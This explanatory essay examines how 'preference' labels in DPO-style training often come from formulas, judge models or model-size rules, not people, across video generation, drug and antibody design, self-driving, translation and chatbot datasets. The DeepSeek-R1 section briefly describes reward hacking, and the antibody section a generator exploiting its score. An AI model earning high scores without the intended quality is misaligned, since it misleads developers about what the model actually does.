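*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes IPO for controlling the ratio between two outputs' probabilities but not how far each probability has moved from the starting model. Suppose two outputs each start with a probability of 10 percent and the target ratio is 1.65. The model could meet it with probabilities of 1.65 and 1 percent, having shifted most of the pair's original 20 percent to outputs that nobody compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concede in an appendix that many solutions fit equally well when the comparisons don't cover everything the model can produce, and comparisons can never cover everything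 a video generator can produce. More recent work on the underlying problem includes *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), which trains reward models with an added term that keeps the best-fitting margin finite.

It is unknown how much this affected VideoDPO. The result describes a model trained to the limit, and the experiments behind it used three or four abstract options, with 18,000 training steps in the smallest cases. VideoDPO's generator saw each pair only two or three times, and stopping early also restrains a model. The safer conclusion is that with labels like these, β no longer restrains the model, so the length of training has to.

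### What training did to VideoCrafter2

Liu and colleagues applied their method to three video generators and examined one of them, VideoCrafter2, most closely.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| VBench total | 80.44 | 81.93 |
| VBench quality score | 82.20 | 83.07 |
| VBench semantic score | 73.42 | 77.38 |
| Dynamic degree | 42.50 | 32.64 |
| HPS | 0.258 | 0.261 |
| PickScore | 20.65 | 20.65 |

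The VBench total also rose for the other two generators, by 0.85 and 0.50 points. Since OmniScore and VBench share most of their visual measurements, these gains mainly show that training raised the scores it was meant to raise. That is still an achievement, because simpler methods failed. Training on pairs ranked by a single measurement, whether text match, aesthetic quality or subject consistency, lowered VideoCrafter2's total to between 77.05 and 80.20. Training only on the winning videos, without the losers, lowered it to 78.78. Each winner was only the best of four attempts at the same prompt, and the winners were evidently not good enough to imitate.

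The rise in the semantic score is surprising because text counts for so little in OmniScore. That rise accounts for slightly more than half of the gain in the total. The score for showing several requested objects together went from 40.66 to 52.29, and the score for the requested scene from 55.29 to 71.07. The weighting of unusual pairs seems to be responsible, because with all pairs weighted equally the semantic score was 73.32, about where it began. There is reason for caution, though, because the semantic scores of the other two generators fell slightly. Also, the VBench results for two of the weighting settings match those for generating two and three videos per prompt to the last digit, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying mistake.

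HPS and PickScore are the closest thing here to a human judgment, because both are models trained on people's choices between images to predict which image people would choose. PickScore didn't change. HPS rose by 0.003, which is hard to interpret because T2V-Turbo, a rival generator, scored only 0.004 above the untrained VideoCrafter2, even though its developers had trained it directly on a version of HPS. Neither predictor was trained on videos, so both could miss an improvement in movement. These results give little support to the claim that users would prefer the new videos, but they don't refute it.

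The fall in dynamic degree looks like a side effect of the formula. Huang and colleagues had warned that a completely still video can do well on consistency, flicker and smoothness. In OmniScore, those three account for 12 of the 25 points and movement for 4, so a generator could raise its score by producing videos with less movement.

The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The "before" figures for VideoCrafter2 almost exactly match those in *T2V-Turbo* (2024), so Liu and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the test again. The two teams' tests don't seem comparable on dynamic degree, since T2V-Turbo scores 49.17 in its developers' paper and 27.78 in *VideoDPO*, a difference twice as large as VideoCrafter2's apparent loss. Dynamic degree rose after training for both generators whose "before" figures don't appear to be copied. VideoCrafter2's motion smoothness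 appears to fall from 97.73 to 92.18, but the two figures may be on different scales, since the first becomes 93.07 under OmniScore's rescaling.

People might not mind less movement. *DenseDPO* (2025) reports that human labellers tend to choose slow-motion clips without visible faults over livelier clips with visible faults. It treats this preference as a bias to correct, which is reasonable if the aim is a generator that can show fast motion. But given this preference, a fall in dynamic degree can't by itself show that training moved away from what people prefer.

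Liu and colleagues do not report asking people to compare videos from before and after training, which would have directly tested whether people preferred the results. Another team made this comparison for a method with a confusingly similar name, "Video-DPO", which trains on human feedback. In the *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), three annotators judged each new video against one from the model before this training. They preferred the trained model's videos by a modest margin, 55 percent to 45, with ties split equally.

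### How OmniScore compares with people's ratings

A later paper provides some of the missing evidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding*, used OmniScore as a baseline for their own reward model. People had given 2,170 videos an overall rating of 0, 1 or 2, and OmniScore matched their rating 37.4 percent of the time. Picking a rating at random would match 33.3 percent of the time, and the best model tested reached 71.6 percent.

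That is a poor result, but VideoDPO uses OmniScore only to rank four videos made from the same prompt, and a score can rank videos well even if it is consistently too high or too low. Correlations are not affected by a consistent error of this kind, and OmniScore did better on them. On one dataset, its correlation with people's ratings of text match was 0.47, against 0.51 for the best model. On another it was 0.33 against 0.60, and OmniScore's rating was exactly right for 29.2 percent of videos and within one point on a five-point scale for 78.6 percent. These results probably describe the text measurement alone, which has almost no weight in OmniScore's total.

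Another of their tests shows that the prompt rarely changes the winner. Kim and colleagues collected 600 pairs of videos with similar content but a different order or manner of events, such as a toddler who plays and then drinks in one video and does the reverse in the other. Each pair came with two descriptions, one for each video, so the winner should change with the description. OmniScore picked the right video for both descriptions in 6.0 percent of pairs. Its accuracy was 47.7 percent on one description and 53.8 percent on the other, which implies that the same video won under both in about 89 percent of pairs. The low weight on text can't be the only cause, because most of the other reward models also did poorly on the order of events, including some tested on text match alone.

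The test closest to how VideoDPO uses the score gave a more favourable result. Kim and colleagues generated eight videos per prompt with each of two generators and kept the one with the highest OmniScore. The selected videos followed their prompts better than randomly picked ones on six of seven measures for both generators. But automatic graders made that assessment. It is still unknown how often people would choose the video OmniScore ranks highest over the one it ranks lowest, which matters most in deciding whether the word "preferred" is accurate.

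That question could be answered without training on human labels. *IsoVRBench* (2026) builds reward models for video without human feedback, then has people judge the generators trained with them, in 240 comparisons over 80 prompts. Two of these generators each won more comparisons than a generator whose reward model was trained on human choices. The ranking is tentative because the raters agreed only 59.4 percent of the time, not far above chance. A test of that size would still be small compared with the 40,000 videos that Liu and colleagues generated and scored.

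## When is it harmless to call a formula's ranking a preference?

Researchers have a good defence for calling a formula's ranking a preference, because "preference optimization" is the name of a family of algorithms that includes DPO. Specialists don't expect it to involve people, just as they don't expect a genetic algorithm to involve DNA. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey ways to improve self-driving models after their initial training. They define preference-based training by the form of its data: pairs of driving behaviours, one marked preferred and the other rejected. In their examples, the pairs come from safety rules, a vision-language model, or moments when a human driver took over.

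In protein design, calling a formula's ranking a preference is common enough to appear in paper titles. The bibliography of *Structure-Aware Antibody Design with Affinity-Optimized Inverse Folding* (2025) lists papers on "designability preference optimization" and "direct energy-based preference optimization", and nobody would take either phrase to mean human opinion. *EnerBridge-DPO* (2025) describes a model that proposes amino-acid sequences for a protein of a given shape. It contrasts its method with typical DPO, which relies on human feedback, and calls energy values its "preference oracle".

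This defence covers the algorithm's name but not everything researchers say about it. In *Antigen-specific Antibody Multi-modal Foundation Model for Functional Antibody Design*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank antibodies by software scores, yet they justify their training method by saying that standard DPO leads to "suboptimal alignment with human preferences". The phrase probably comes from work on chatbots, and it does little harm because people have no preferences among antibodies. Such wording matters more in driving, where people do care about the result. Yang and colleagues' definition allows pairs from any source, but they also write that the method's success depends on how far the comparisons "reflect real-world human preferences". So whether the label is harmless depends on what the ranking is supposed to capture.

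### Molecules ranked by binding energy

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, and a lower binding energy means a tighter attachment. In *Aligning Target-Aware Molecule Diffusion Models with Exact Energy Optimization*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) present AliDiff, a method for training a model to design small molecules that fit a pocket in a given protein. For each pocket, they took two candidate molecules from an existing dataset and marked the one with the lower binding energy as the winner.

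The training goal is the same as in RLHF, but Gu and colleagues point out that their reward is "a known black-box function, unlike typical RLHF". Software can compute it for any molecule, but slowly, so the researchers save computing time by ranking a fixed set of molecules in advance. The pairs were never meant to record a person's opinion, so none is missing from them.

Because Gu and colleagues know the reward, they can also avoid the false certainty of labels made by a formula. Instead of treating the winner as certain to win, they use the Bradley–Terry probability for the energy gap. As with OmniScore, this probability depends on the units. Switching from kilocalories to kilojoules would turn a 73 to 27 split into 98 to 2. That is harmless here because the percentage isn't a forecast of anyone's choices. The formula for the ideal model contains the reward only as r/β, so switching to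 kilojoules has the same effect as lowering β, which developers have to tune anyway.

Gu and colleagues tested the molecules with AutoDock Vina, a program that estimates how tightly a molecule binds, and with standard scores for drug-likeness and ease of synthesis.

| Model | Average estimated binding energy (lower is better) | Drug-likeness (higher is better) | Ease of synthesis (higher is better) |
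|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on pairs | −6.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| DPO, using only the ranking | −6.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| AliDiff, using the energy gaps | −7.07 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| AliDiff, with ease of synthesis added to the reward | −6.87 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The last row involves a human judgement that the others don't. How tightly a molecule binds is a physical fact, but how much binding to give up for a molecule that is easier to make depends on a laboratory's budget and aims. Gu and colleagues argue that binding usually matters more in drug discovery and that the other two scores serve mainly as rough filters. That is reasonable, but a chemist could reasonably disagree. *BoKDiff* (Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Yazdani-Jahromi and Ozmen Garibay, 2025) ranks molecules by a weighted sum of all three properties and treats the weights as settings to tune, though they reflect somebody's priorities even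 if each property is a fact about the molecule.

### Does the computed energy measure real binding?

A ranking by energy can still be wrong, because the energy is an estimate. AliDiff's results come from software, and Gu and colleagues leave its use in real drug discovery to future work. Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues call laboratory validation of new molecules "infeasible" and, like earlier researchers, rely on computed approximations.

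The doubt is greater for antibodies, the immune proteins that attach to a specific target called an antigen. Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Antigen-Specific Antibody Design via Direct Energy-based Preference Optimization*, trained a model to design the loop that contributes most to which antigen an antibody attaches to. The model first learned from real antibodies and then generated new ones. Software calculated the energy of each amino acid in the loop, and these energies determined which designs counted as preferred. The researchers handled attraction and repulsion separately because the two can pull the training in opposite directions.

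Zhou and colleagues distinguish their training from the usual alignment of chatbots and image generators, which they write "further increases users' satisfaction". Their own training is meant to help a model with too little data "understand the essence of nature". The distinction is right, though the wording is rather grand.

Their energies came from Rosetta, a widely used program for modelling proteins. According to Shi and colleagues, Rosetta's scores correlate poorly with binding strength measured in experiments. If so, the wrong design may be marked as the winner in many of the pairs, and asking the public about them would not help. Shi and colleagues instead score each design with a reproduction of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how molecules fit together. They worried that their generator would learn to exploit this score, so they added a second one for how natural the amino-acid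 sequence looks. A design counts as preferred only if it leads by at least 0.2 on the first score and 0.1 on the second. The two scores have a correlation of only 0.13, so the second adds a separate check.

After this training, the average AlphaFold-based score rose from 0.870 to 0.892. Since the winners were chosen partly by this score, the rise is weak evidence that the antibodies bind better. Laboratory measurements would be much stronger evidence.

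Rankings of computer programs or mathematical answers have the same weakness in a simpler form. Suppose a developer ranks two sorting programs by a set of tests that never includes an empty list. A program that crashes on empty lists could win. The crash would prove the ranking wrong, whatever programmers thought of the code. In mathematics, a check of the final answer can reward a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. Both problems are good reasons to write better tests, but not to ask people which program or answer they prefer. Their preferences would matter only if the developer also claimed that the winning program was easier to read or the winning proof more elegant.

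### Whose disagreement counts

These cases suggest that readers can test any paper by asking whether a person's disagreement with the ranking would be evidence that the ranking is wrong. If not, "preference" is a harmless technical term. Otherwise, calling the ranking a preference is a claim about people and needs evidence from them.

A biochemist who doubts that molecule A binds more tightly than molecule B may well be right, but she is predicting the result of an experiment, and the experiment could prove her wrong. If the claim is that viewers prefer video A to video B, and viewers as a group like B better, no comparable test could prove them wrong. One viewer's disagreement would be weak evidence, since tastes differ, but consistent disagreement among many viewers would show that the claim is false.

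Whether the word "preference" is harmless depends on the claim as well as the formula. Liu and colleagues need viewers to check VideoDPO's ranking because they claim to match users' preferences. They wouldn't if they claimed only that the winning videos scored higher on flicker, sharpness and the other measurements. When a score has several ingredients, a reader may also have to apply the test to each ingredient and then to the weights.

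### Safe driving and good driving

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, trained a self-driving model on a mixture of facts and judgements. The model chooses a path for the next four seconds from a list of 8,192, which the researchers built by grouping similar paths from recordings of human driving. They rate each path partly by its distance from the one the human driver took in the same situation, and partly by the PDM score (PDMS), which a simulator calculates:

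PDMS = no collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each ingredient runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The first two measure whether the car avoids causing a collision and stays where cars can drive, and a zero on either makes the whole score zero. The others go into a weighted average, and a completely uncomfortable ride lowers that average by as much as losing 40 percent of the progress score.

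To combine the two ratings, Shang and colleagues turn distance into a similarity that shrinks exponentially as the distance grows. They take the logarithms of the similarity and the PDMS and give them weights of 0.1 and 1. Within one scene, this ranks the paths by

log(PDMS) − 0.1 × distance from the human path.

A path with a PDMS of 0.8 therefore beats one with 0.9 only if it is at least 1.18 units closer to the human path. To make a preference pair, the researchers sample 1,024 paths from the model. The winner is the path with the highest combined score, and the loser is the path closest to the human driver's among those with a PDMS below 0.3. Training on such pairs teaches the model to avoid paths that look human but are dangerous.

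The ranking has some human input because a driver chose the reference path, but nobody compared that path with the alternatives. Before the DPO stage, the model's PDMS, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 82.5 with human similarity alone, 87.2 with the rules alone and 88.8 with both. The rules alone produced aggressive driving and more collisions. DPO then raised the score to 90.0. As with VideoDPO, this gain is on the score used to choose the pairs, but the model also had the highest overall driving score of five systems, 62.02, on a second simulated benchmark, Bench2Drive. Its comfort score there was 26.79, while the highest comfort score was 46.01. A simulator cannot determine whether passengers would accept less comfort in exchange for better overall driving.

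Shang and colleagues mostly describe their goal as safety, and they concede that PDMS "remains a predefined weighted composite metric" that can't capture every risk. So they don't claim much about people's tastes. The word "preferred" is as harmless for collisions as it is for molecules, because a passenger's opinion doesn't affect whether two cars touched. But passengers' opinions are evidence about how to balance comfort and progress, and nobody had asked for them. Yang and colleagues point out that fixed driving rules also tend to miss whether a driver yields at the right time, which other road users can judge but a distance threshold doesn't measure.

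*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested EPDMS, an extended version of the score that adds lane keeping and obedience to traffic lights, among other things. The team first scored trained human drivers, who averaged only 0.90 out of 1 on the test scenes. The drivers lost points for progress and lane keeping, for example when they briefly moved over to pass a stopped vehicle. Song and colleagues argue that a score in line with expert preferences should give these drivers full marks. That standard is too strict because trained drivers also make mistakes, but passing a stopped vehicle is hardly a mistake.

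The researchers then collected 1,166 pairs of paths, each with one human path and one alternative, and an annotator chose the better path. EPDMS matched the annotator's choice in 41.4 percent of the pairs, which is worse than chance. We can infer little about ordinary driving from this, because the researchers had picked situations in which they expected the metric to fail. In 503 of the pairs, the paths differed only in their progress score, so EPDMS necessarily scored the faster one higher, and the annotator chose the slower human path in 304 of them. The annotator was also the paper's main author. The result does show that a knowledgeable person can reject the metric's choice for sensible reasons, but other people might not agree with this annotator.

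EPDMS already makes some allowance for such disagreement. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that the metric waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, in effect treating the driver's behaviour as evidence that the rule doesn't fit the situation. The formula that Song and colleagues print has no such exemption. If they also scored the paths without it, the official metric would probably agree with their annotator more often, at least where the human driver had left the lane. The exemption would not help much with the pairs that differed only in progress, because it applies only when the human driver scores zero.

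### Sounds and translations

Tango 2, a text-to-audio generator from 2024, learned from clips that a model had ranked by how well each sound matched its description. The model stands in for listeners, so only their judgments can show how well it ranks the clips. If the description mentions a barking dog and listeners hear no dog in the higher-ranked clip, that is good evidence that the ranking is wrong.

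The same is true of translation, where Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, did ask people. They used their method, a variant of DPO, to improve a translation model called ALMA. For each source sentence they had three translations, from GPT-4, ALMA and a human translator. Two neural networks, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated all three. The translation with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and the lowest-rated became the rejected one. The human translation was the preferred one only 17 to 27 percent of the time, depending on the language.

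That isn't as odd as it sounds, because human translations can be careless. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the human translator kept the abbreviation of Haiti's electoral council but left out its name, which GPT-4 included. Omissions like this are close to matters of fact, whereas naturalness is much more for readers to judge. The two rating networks' scores correlate strongly with human judgements, so they carry some information about both omissions and naturalness, but a model trained on the networks' choices might also learn their quirks.

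Xu and colleagues raised this worry in a section on whether the new translations were really better or "Just Metric-Preferred". They rebuilt the training pairs using only one of the two networks, and the ratings from the other still improved. So did the ratings from BLEURT, a metric from a different family. These results are reassuring, although automatic metrics can share blind spots. They also argue that their method's gains can't come from metric bias alone, because DPO and ordinary training on the winning translations had both failed to raise the ratings consistently. This argument is less convincing, since the failure of two methods reveals little about why another one succeeded.

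The human evaluation is better evidence. Four people who spoke Chinese and English rated translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had produced them. The average rating rose from 4.86 before training to 5.16 after. The published win rates count a tie as a win for both models. When ties are counted separately, the new translation was better for 37.5 percent of the sentences, the old one for 22.2 percent, and 40.3 percent were tied.

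This was a modest test, with one person judging each sentence and only one of the ten translation directions covered. By KIWI-XXL's ratings, translations from Chinese into English had improved more than those from the other four languages, so readers might notice less improvement in other directions. The evaluation also compared the finished models, so it can't show how often bilingual readers would have agreed with the two networks about which translation in a training pair was better. Still, these readers on the whole agreed with the metrics when they could have disagreed.

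## Whose preference is it when a language model picks the winner?

Developers who train a chatbot without human annotators usually use a judge model. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, but a judge model can rate it from a description in ordinary words, so its labels look much more like a person's than a flicker score does. Some human judgement reaches these labels through the developers' instructions and the human writing and feedback that the judge model learned from. But no person compares the two answers in a pair, so someone has to test whether people would choose the same one.

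### GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge for a large public dataset. The researchers took 63,967 prompts from six existing collections. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 itself to small open models, and collected an answer from each. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. To keep the ratings consistent, the researchers described what each score meant, showed GPT-4 all four answers together, and required a reason for each rating.

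Cui and colleagues then averaged the four ratings for each answer. In any pair of answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher average counts as chosen. The dataset contains 340,025 such pairs. According to *Olmo 3*, the preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 was later built in the same style.

The composite score averages GPT-4's ratings using weights the researchers chose. Suppose GPT-4 gives answer A 5 for following instructions, 2 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, and gives answer B 3, 5, 4 and 3. With equal weights, A wins by 4.0 to 3.75. If truthfulness counted double, B would win by 4.0 to 3.6. So even if GPT-4 rated each quality exactly as people do, the choice between the more helpful answer and the more truthful one would still depend on the researchers' decision to weight all four qualities equally.

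The equal weights seem to have done little harm. GPT-4 also gave each answer a single overall score. The researchers trained one reward model on these overall scores and another on the averages, adding the same human-labelled data to both. The first model predicted people's choices 69.9 percent of the time, and the second 71.0 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because GPT-4 saw only one answer at a time when it gave the overall scores.

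Cui and colleagues say openly that an AI did the judging. They call their method "AI feedback", and their table of preference datasets has a column that marks each annotator as human or AI. The comparison of video datasets described earlier had no such column.

### DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, is less clear about this. The developers used fixed rules to reward correct mathematics and code. For general questions, they used reward models "to capture human preferences in complex and nuanced scenarios". But the preferences behind the helpfulness reward came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model from the same company.

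DeepSeek-V3 compared two candidate answers to each question four times, using a prompt format from Arena-Hard, an automatic test for chatbots. Because judge models can favour an answer because of its position, the developers randomly assigned the labels A and B each time. They averaged the four judgements and kept a pair only if the scores differed by more than 1. They also made sure that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs for training the reward model.

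These precautions make the labels more consistent, though they could have gone slightly further. With random ordering, one pair in eight would appear in the same order all four times, whereas using each order twice would cancel a simple position bias. Dropping close pairs probably also removes many on which people would disagree. But if DeepSeek-V3 consistently favours a style that users dislike, asking it four times won't correct that bias.

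In the account of the helpfulness reward, people's only role was to supply some of the prompts, which came from users who had agreed to share their data. The rest came from public datasets. The account doesn't mention anyone comparing two answers or checking DeepSeek-V3's choices. However, the developers write that they built on DeepSeek-V3's training pipeline, so human judgements may have had some influence earlier. A separate safety reward used 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines, but its description doesn't identify who or what marked them.

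The developers also appeal to human preferences to justify a simple formula. R1 sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so they added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. They kept this reward although it slightly lowered performance, because it "aligns with human preferences" and makes the reasoning easier to read. This is a sensible guess about readers, and more believable than the claim about helpfulness, since few people want an English explanation to switch into Chinese halfway through.

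R1's developers used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. More steps with it could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without having the quality the scores are supposed to measure. Reward models trained on people's choices have the same weakness, so the problem is not specific to DeepSeek-V3's labels.

### How often models and people agree

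In a widely cited test from 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people matched one another. Cui and colleagues found only 59.7 percent agreement. Much of the difference comes from ties, which Zheng and colleagues left out and Cui and colleagues counted as a third possible verdict. With three verdicts, random guessing would match only 33 percent of the time. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate of about 65 percent.

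Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 matched each student on 59 to 61 percent of the pairs, while the students matched one another on only 55 to 58 percent. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict on 68.6 percent.

Disagreement among people limits how high such agreement figures can go. Suppose that in every pair, 70 percent of people prefer one answer and 30 percent the other. Two people picked at random will agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always picked the more popular answer would match a random person 70 percent of the time, and no judge could do better. A match of 60 percent may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it sounds. A model can also agree with people more often than they agree with one another, just by always picking the more popular answer.

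Cui and colleagues go further and write that GPT-4 "better reflects the collective human preferences". The students matched the majority only 60 to 63 percent of the time, which seems to support this, but the figures for the students and GPT-4 aren't directly comparable. Each student was compared with the majority of the other two students and GPT-4, while GPT-4 was compared with all three students.

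Overall agreement can also hide large errors that happen to cancel. Cui and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train a chatbot, then had GPT-4 and the students compare its answers with those of older OpenAI models. These are its win rates, in percent, on the 266 comparisons where the students had a majority verdict:

| Test set | GPT-4's verdict | Students' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9 | 78.5 |
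| Evol-Instruct | 57.1 | 68.1 |
| UltraChat | 61.0 | 46.3 |
| Average | 67.3 | 64.3 |

The averages differ by only 3 points, but GPT-4 rated the chatbot 11 points lower than the students did on one test set and almost 15 points higher on another. Chance may explain part of this, since each set had at most 100 comparisons, but the close averages are still weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

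### Do the same values win?

An agreement rate counts disagreements but doesn't show whether they follow a pattern, which matters more for training. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a model can learn a consistent bias. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, looked for such patterns by studying which principles annotators favour when two conflict, as they might when a reply to a worried patient can't be both fully accurate and reassuring.

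The researchers used two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which people had chosen between chatbot answers, mostly on matters of safety. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and used GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair fitted each principle better, or whether neither did. In 15 to 20 percent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, so an annotator's choice showed which principle the annotator had put first. From these choices the researchers estimated how strongly each annotator, human or machine, weighted each principle, using a Bradley–Terry-type formula.

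Finally, they compared each model's ranking of the principles with the human one. The table gives the percentage of principle pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. Identical rankings would score 0 and unrelated ones about 50.

| Source of the choices | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 reward model, trained on human choices | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Mistral reward model, trained on human choices | 20.5 | 16.1 |
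| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8 | 16.1 |

DeepSeek-V3, the model that labelled R1's helpfulness pairs, ranked the principles much as people did on PKU-SafeRLHF but no better than chance on HH-RLHF. Buyl and colleagues suggest that the rankings matched on PKU-SafeRLHF because people's overall choices there followed helpfulness more closely than safety, and DeepSeek-V3 also ranks helpfulness highly. In HH-RLHF, people put "be helpful" near the bottom and the rejection of conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty near the top. Good agreement on one dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict agreement on another, partly because the human annotators wanted different things.

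All three general-purpose models mostly ranked support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views above the principles that mattered most to the HH-RLHF annotators. If developers replaced those annotators with any of these models, the labels would shift in a consistent direction, and collecting more labels would not correct the shift.

The percentages for the three general-purpose models on HH-RLHF have standard errors of 5 to 7 points. Both datasets concern safety, so the results may not hold for other requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet or planning a holiday. GPT-4o also determined what each principle implied, so the comparison between models is not neutral, especially for GPT-4o's own result.

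That last problem affects another of their findings. When every principle that favoured either answer favoured the same one, people still chose the other answer 28.9 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3 and 6.9 percent of the time. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. Some are surely careless clicks, and a judge model's consistency is an advantage there. But a person may also have noticed something that wasn't on the list of principles, or read a principle differently from GPT-4o, and this method counts those choices as arbitrary too.

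### Pairs that nobody compared

The size rule, which marks the larger model's answer as chosen, also needs no judge. Geng and colleagues call the underlying idea "delta learning", where delta is the difference in quality between two answers. In the experiment described earlier, training on their pairs raised the model's benchmark average from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for training on Tülu 3's data, which GPT-4o judged. The small model that wrote the chosen answers averaged only 57.5.

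A model can learn from answers no better than its own because DPO trains on the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose both models that write the answers ramble equally, but the larger one makes fewer arithmetic mistakes. The rambling appears on both sides of the pairs and largely cancels, while the difference in arithmetic consistently pushes the trained model towards fewer mistakes. Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple classifier that learns from two inaccurate teachers. The classifier improves if it moves towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, provided the teachers' errors don't reinforce its own. Such reinforcement is rare in a model with many dimensions.

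*Olmo 3* reports a similar result for a reasoning model trained on pairs labelled by model size. The developers filtered the chosen answers for topic and for mentions of other developers, but did not compare the two answers in a pair. Preference training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 72.9, while training it to imitate the chosen answers instead lowered the average to 64.5. Preference training also raised its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 58.8 to 66.3, but lowered its score for following precise instructions from 79.7 to 75.2.

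Nobody knows how often people would pick the larger model's answer in such pairs. Geng and colleagues found that the size rule matched GPT-4o's choice 80.5 percent of the time, and they cite a figure of 65 percent for how often GPT-4 agrees with people. If the judge's disagreements with the size rule were unrelated to its disagreements with people, the size rule would match people about 59 percent of the time. Without that assumption, the two figures are consistent with anything from 46 to 85 percent. They also come from different data and different versions of GPT-4.

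Two studies from 2026 examined what models learn from these pairs. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that any habit more common in one writer than in the other will help to predict the label. If p is the share of a writer's answers that show the habit, guessing from the habit alone identifies the chosen answer with a probability of

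1/2 + 1/2 × |p(larger model) − p(smaller model)|.

If the larger model uses bold type in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent, bold type alone predicts the right label 75 percent of the time. More data won't help, because the same two models write every pair. When the answers come from many writers, a writer with a given habit sometimes wins and sometimes loses.

Their measurements show how strong these clues can be. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answers and the 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers, the chosen answer was longer 82 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent in an older dataset with many writers and a judge model. Leaving length aside, Curci and colleagues tested whether formatting, such as bold type and hash marks, could separate chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems. Given one answer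 of each kind, a simple classifier ranked the chosen one higher 83 percent of the time for one pair of writers and essentially always for another.

Training on such pairs worked poorly. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the older dataset, but lost 0.1 from answers written by a single pair of models. Models trained on single-pair data became much more accurate during training at telling chosen from rejected answers, but did worse on benchmarks, as one would expect if they were learning to recognize the writer. Data from nine writers, still without a judge, gave better averages than single-pair data for three of four models. This supports the explanation, although the researchers didn't remove the style differences directly to see whether performance recovered.

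These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier gains. Among other combinations, Curci and colleagues tested the one used in *Olmo 3*, Qwen3's 32-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter models, but they switched off the written-out reasoning that *Olmo 3*'s reasoning pairs contained. They didn't test the Qwen 2.5 combination that had worked best for Geng and colleagues, and most of the models they trained were smaller. The size rule probably works only for some combinations of writers and learners.

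Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested whether the chosen answer has to be right. They used one model to write all the solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems, and built four training sets: right answers chosen over wrong ones, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. The model they trained started at about 71.1 percent on mathematics tests. All four sets, even wrong over right, raised its score, to between 71.9 and 73.0 percent. Right over wrong raised it most.

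Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Consistent with this, the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in how well one step followed from the last were at least as useful as the full 16,500. The differences among the four sets are small, so their order may not hold up. But training on labels that preferred wrong answers also raised the score, and almost nobody who wants a mathematics problem solved would endorse those labels, so a higher score after training is weak evidence that the labels were right.

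### What the gains can show

The most obvious argument for model labels is that human labels are expensive. Three human judgements on each UltraFeedback pair would take more than a million comparisons. A judge model spares developers that work, and the size rule requires no judging once the answers are written.

A reward model trained on another model's labels can also predict people's choices fairly well. Cui and colleagues trained one only on GPT-4's ratings and tested it on four datasets of human choices. It picked the answer people had preferred 66.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding human-labelled data raised the average to 71.0 percent, but nearly all of the improvement came on the three datasets that had supplied the extra data. On the fourth, which neither version had seen in training, accuracy rose only from 65.1 to 65.2 percent.

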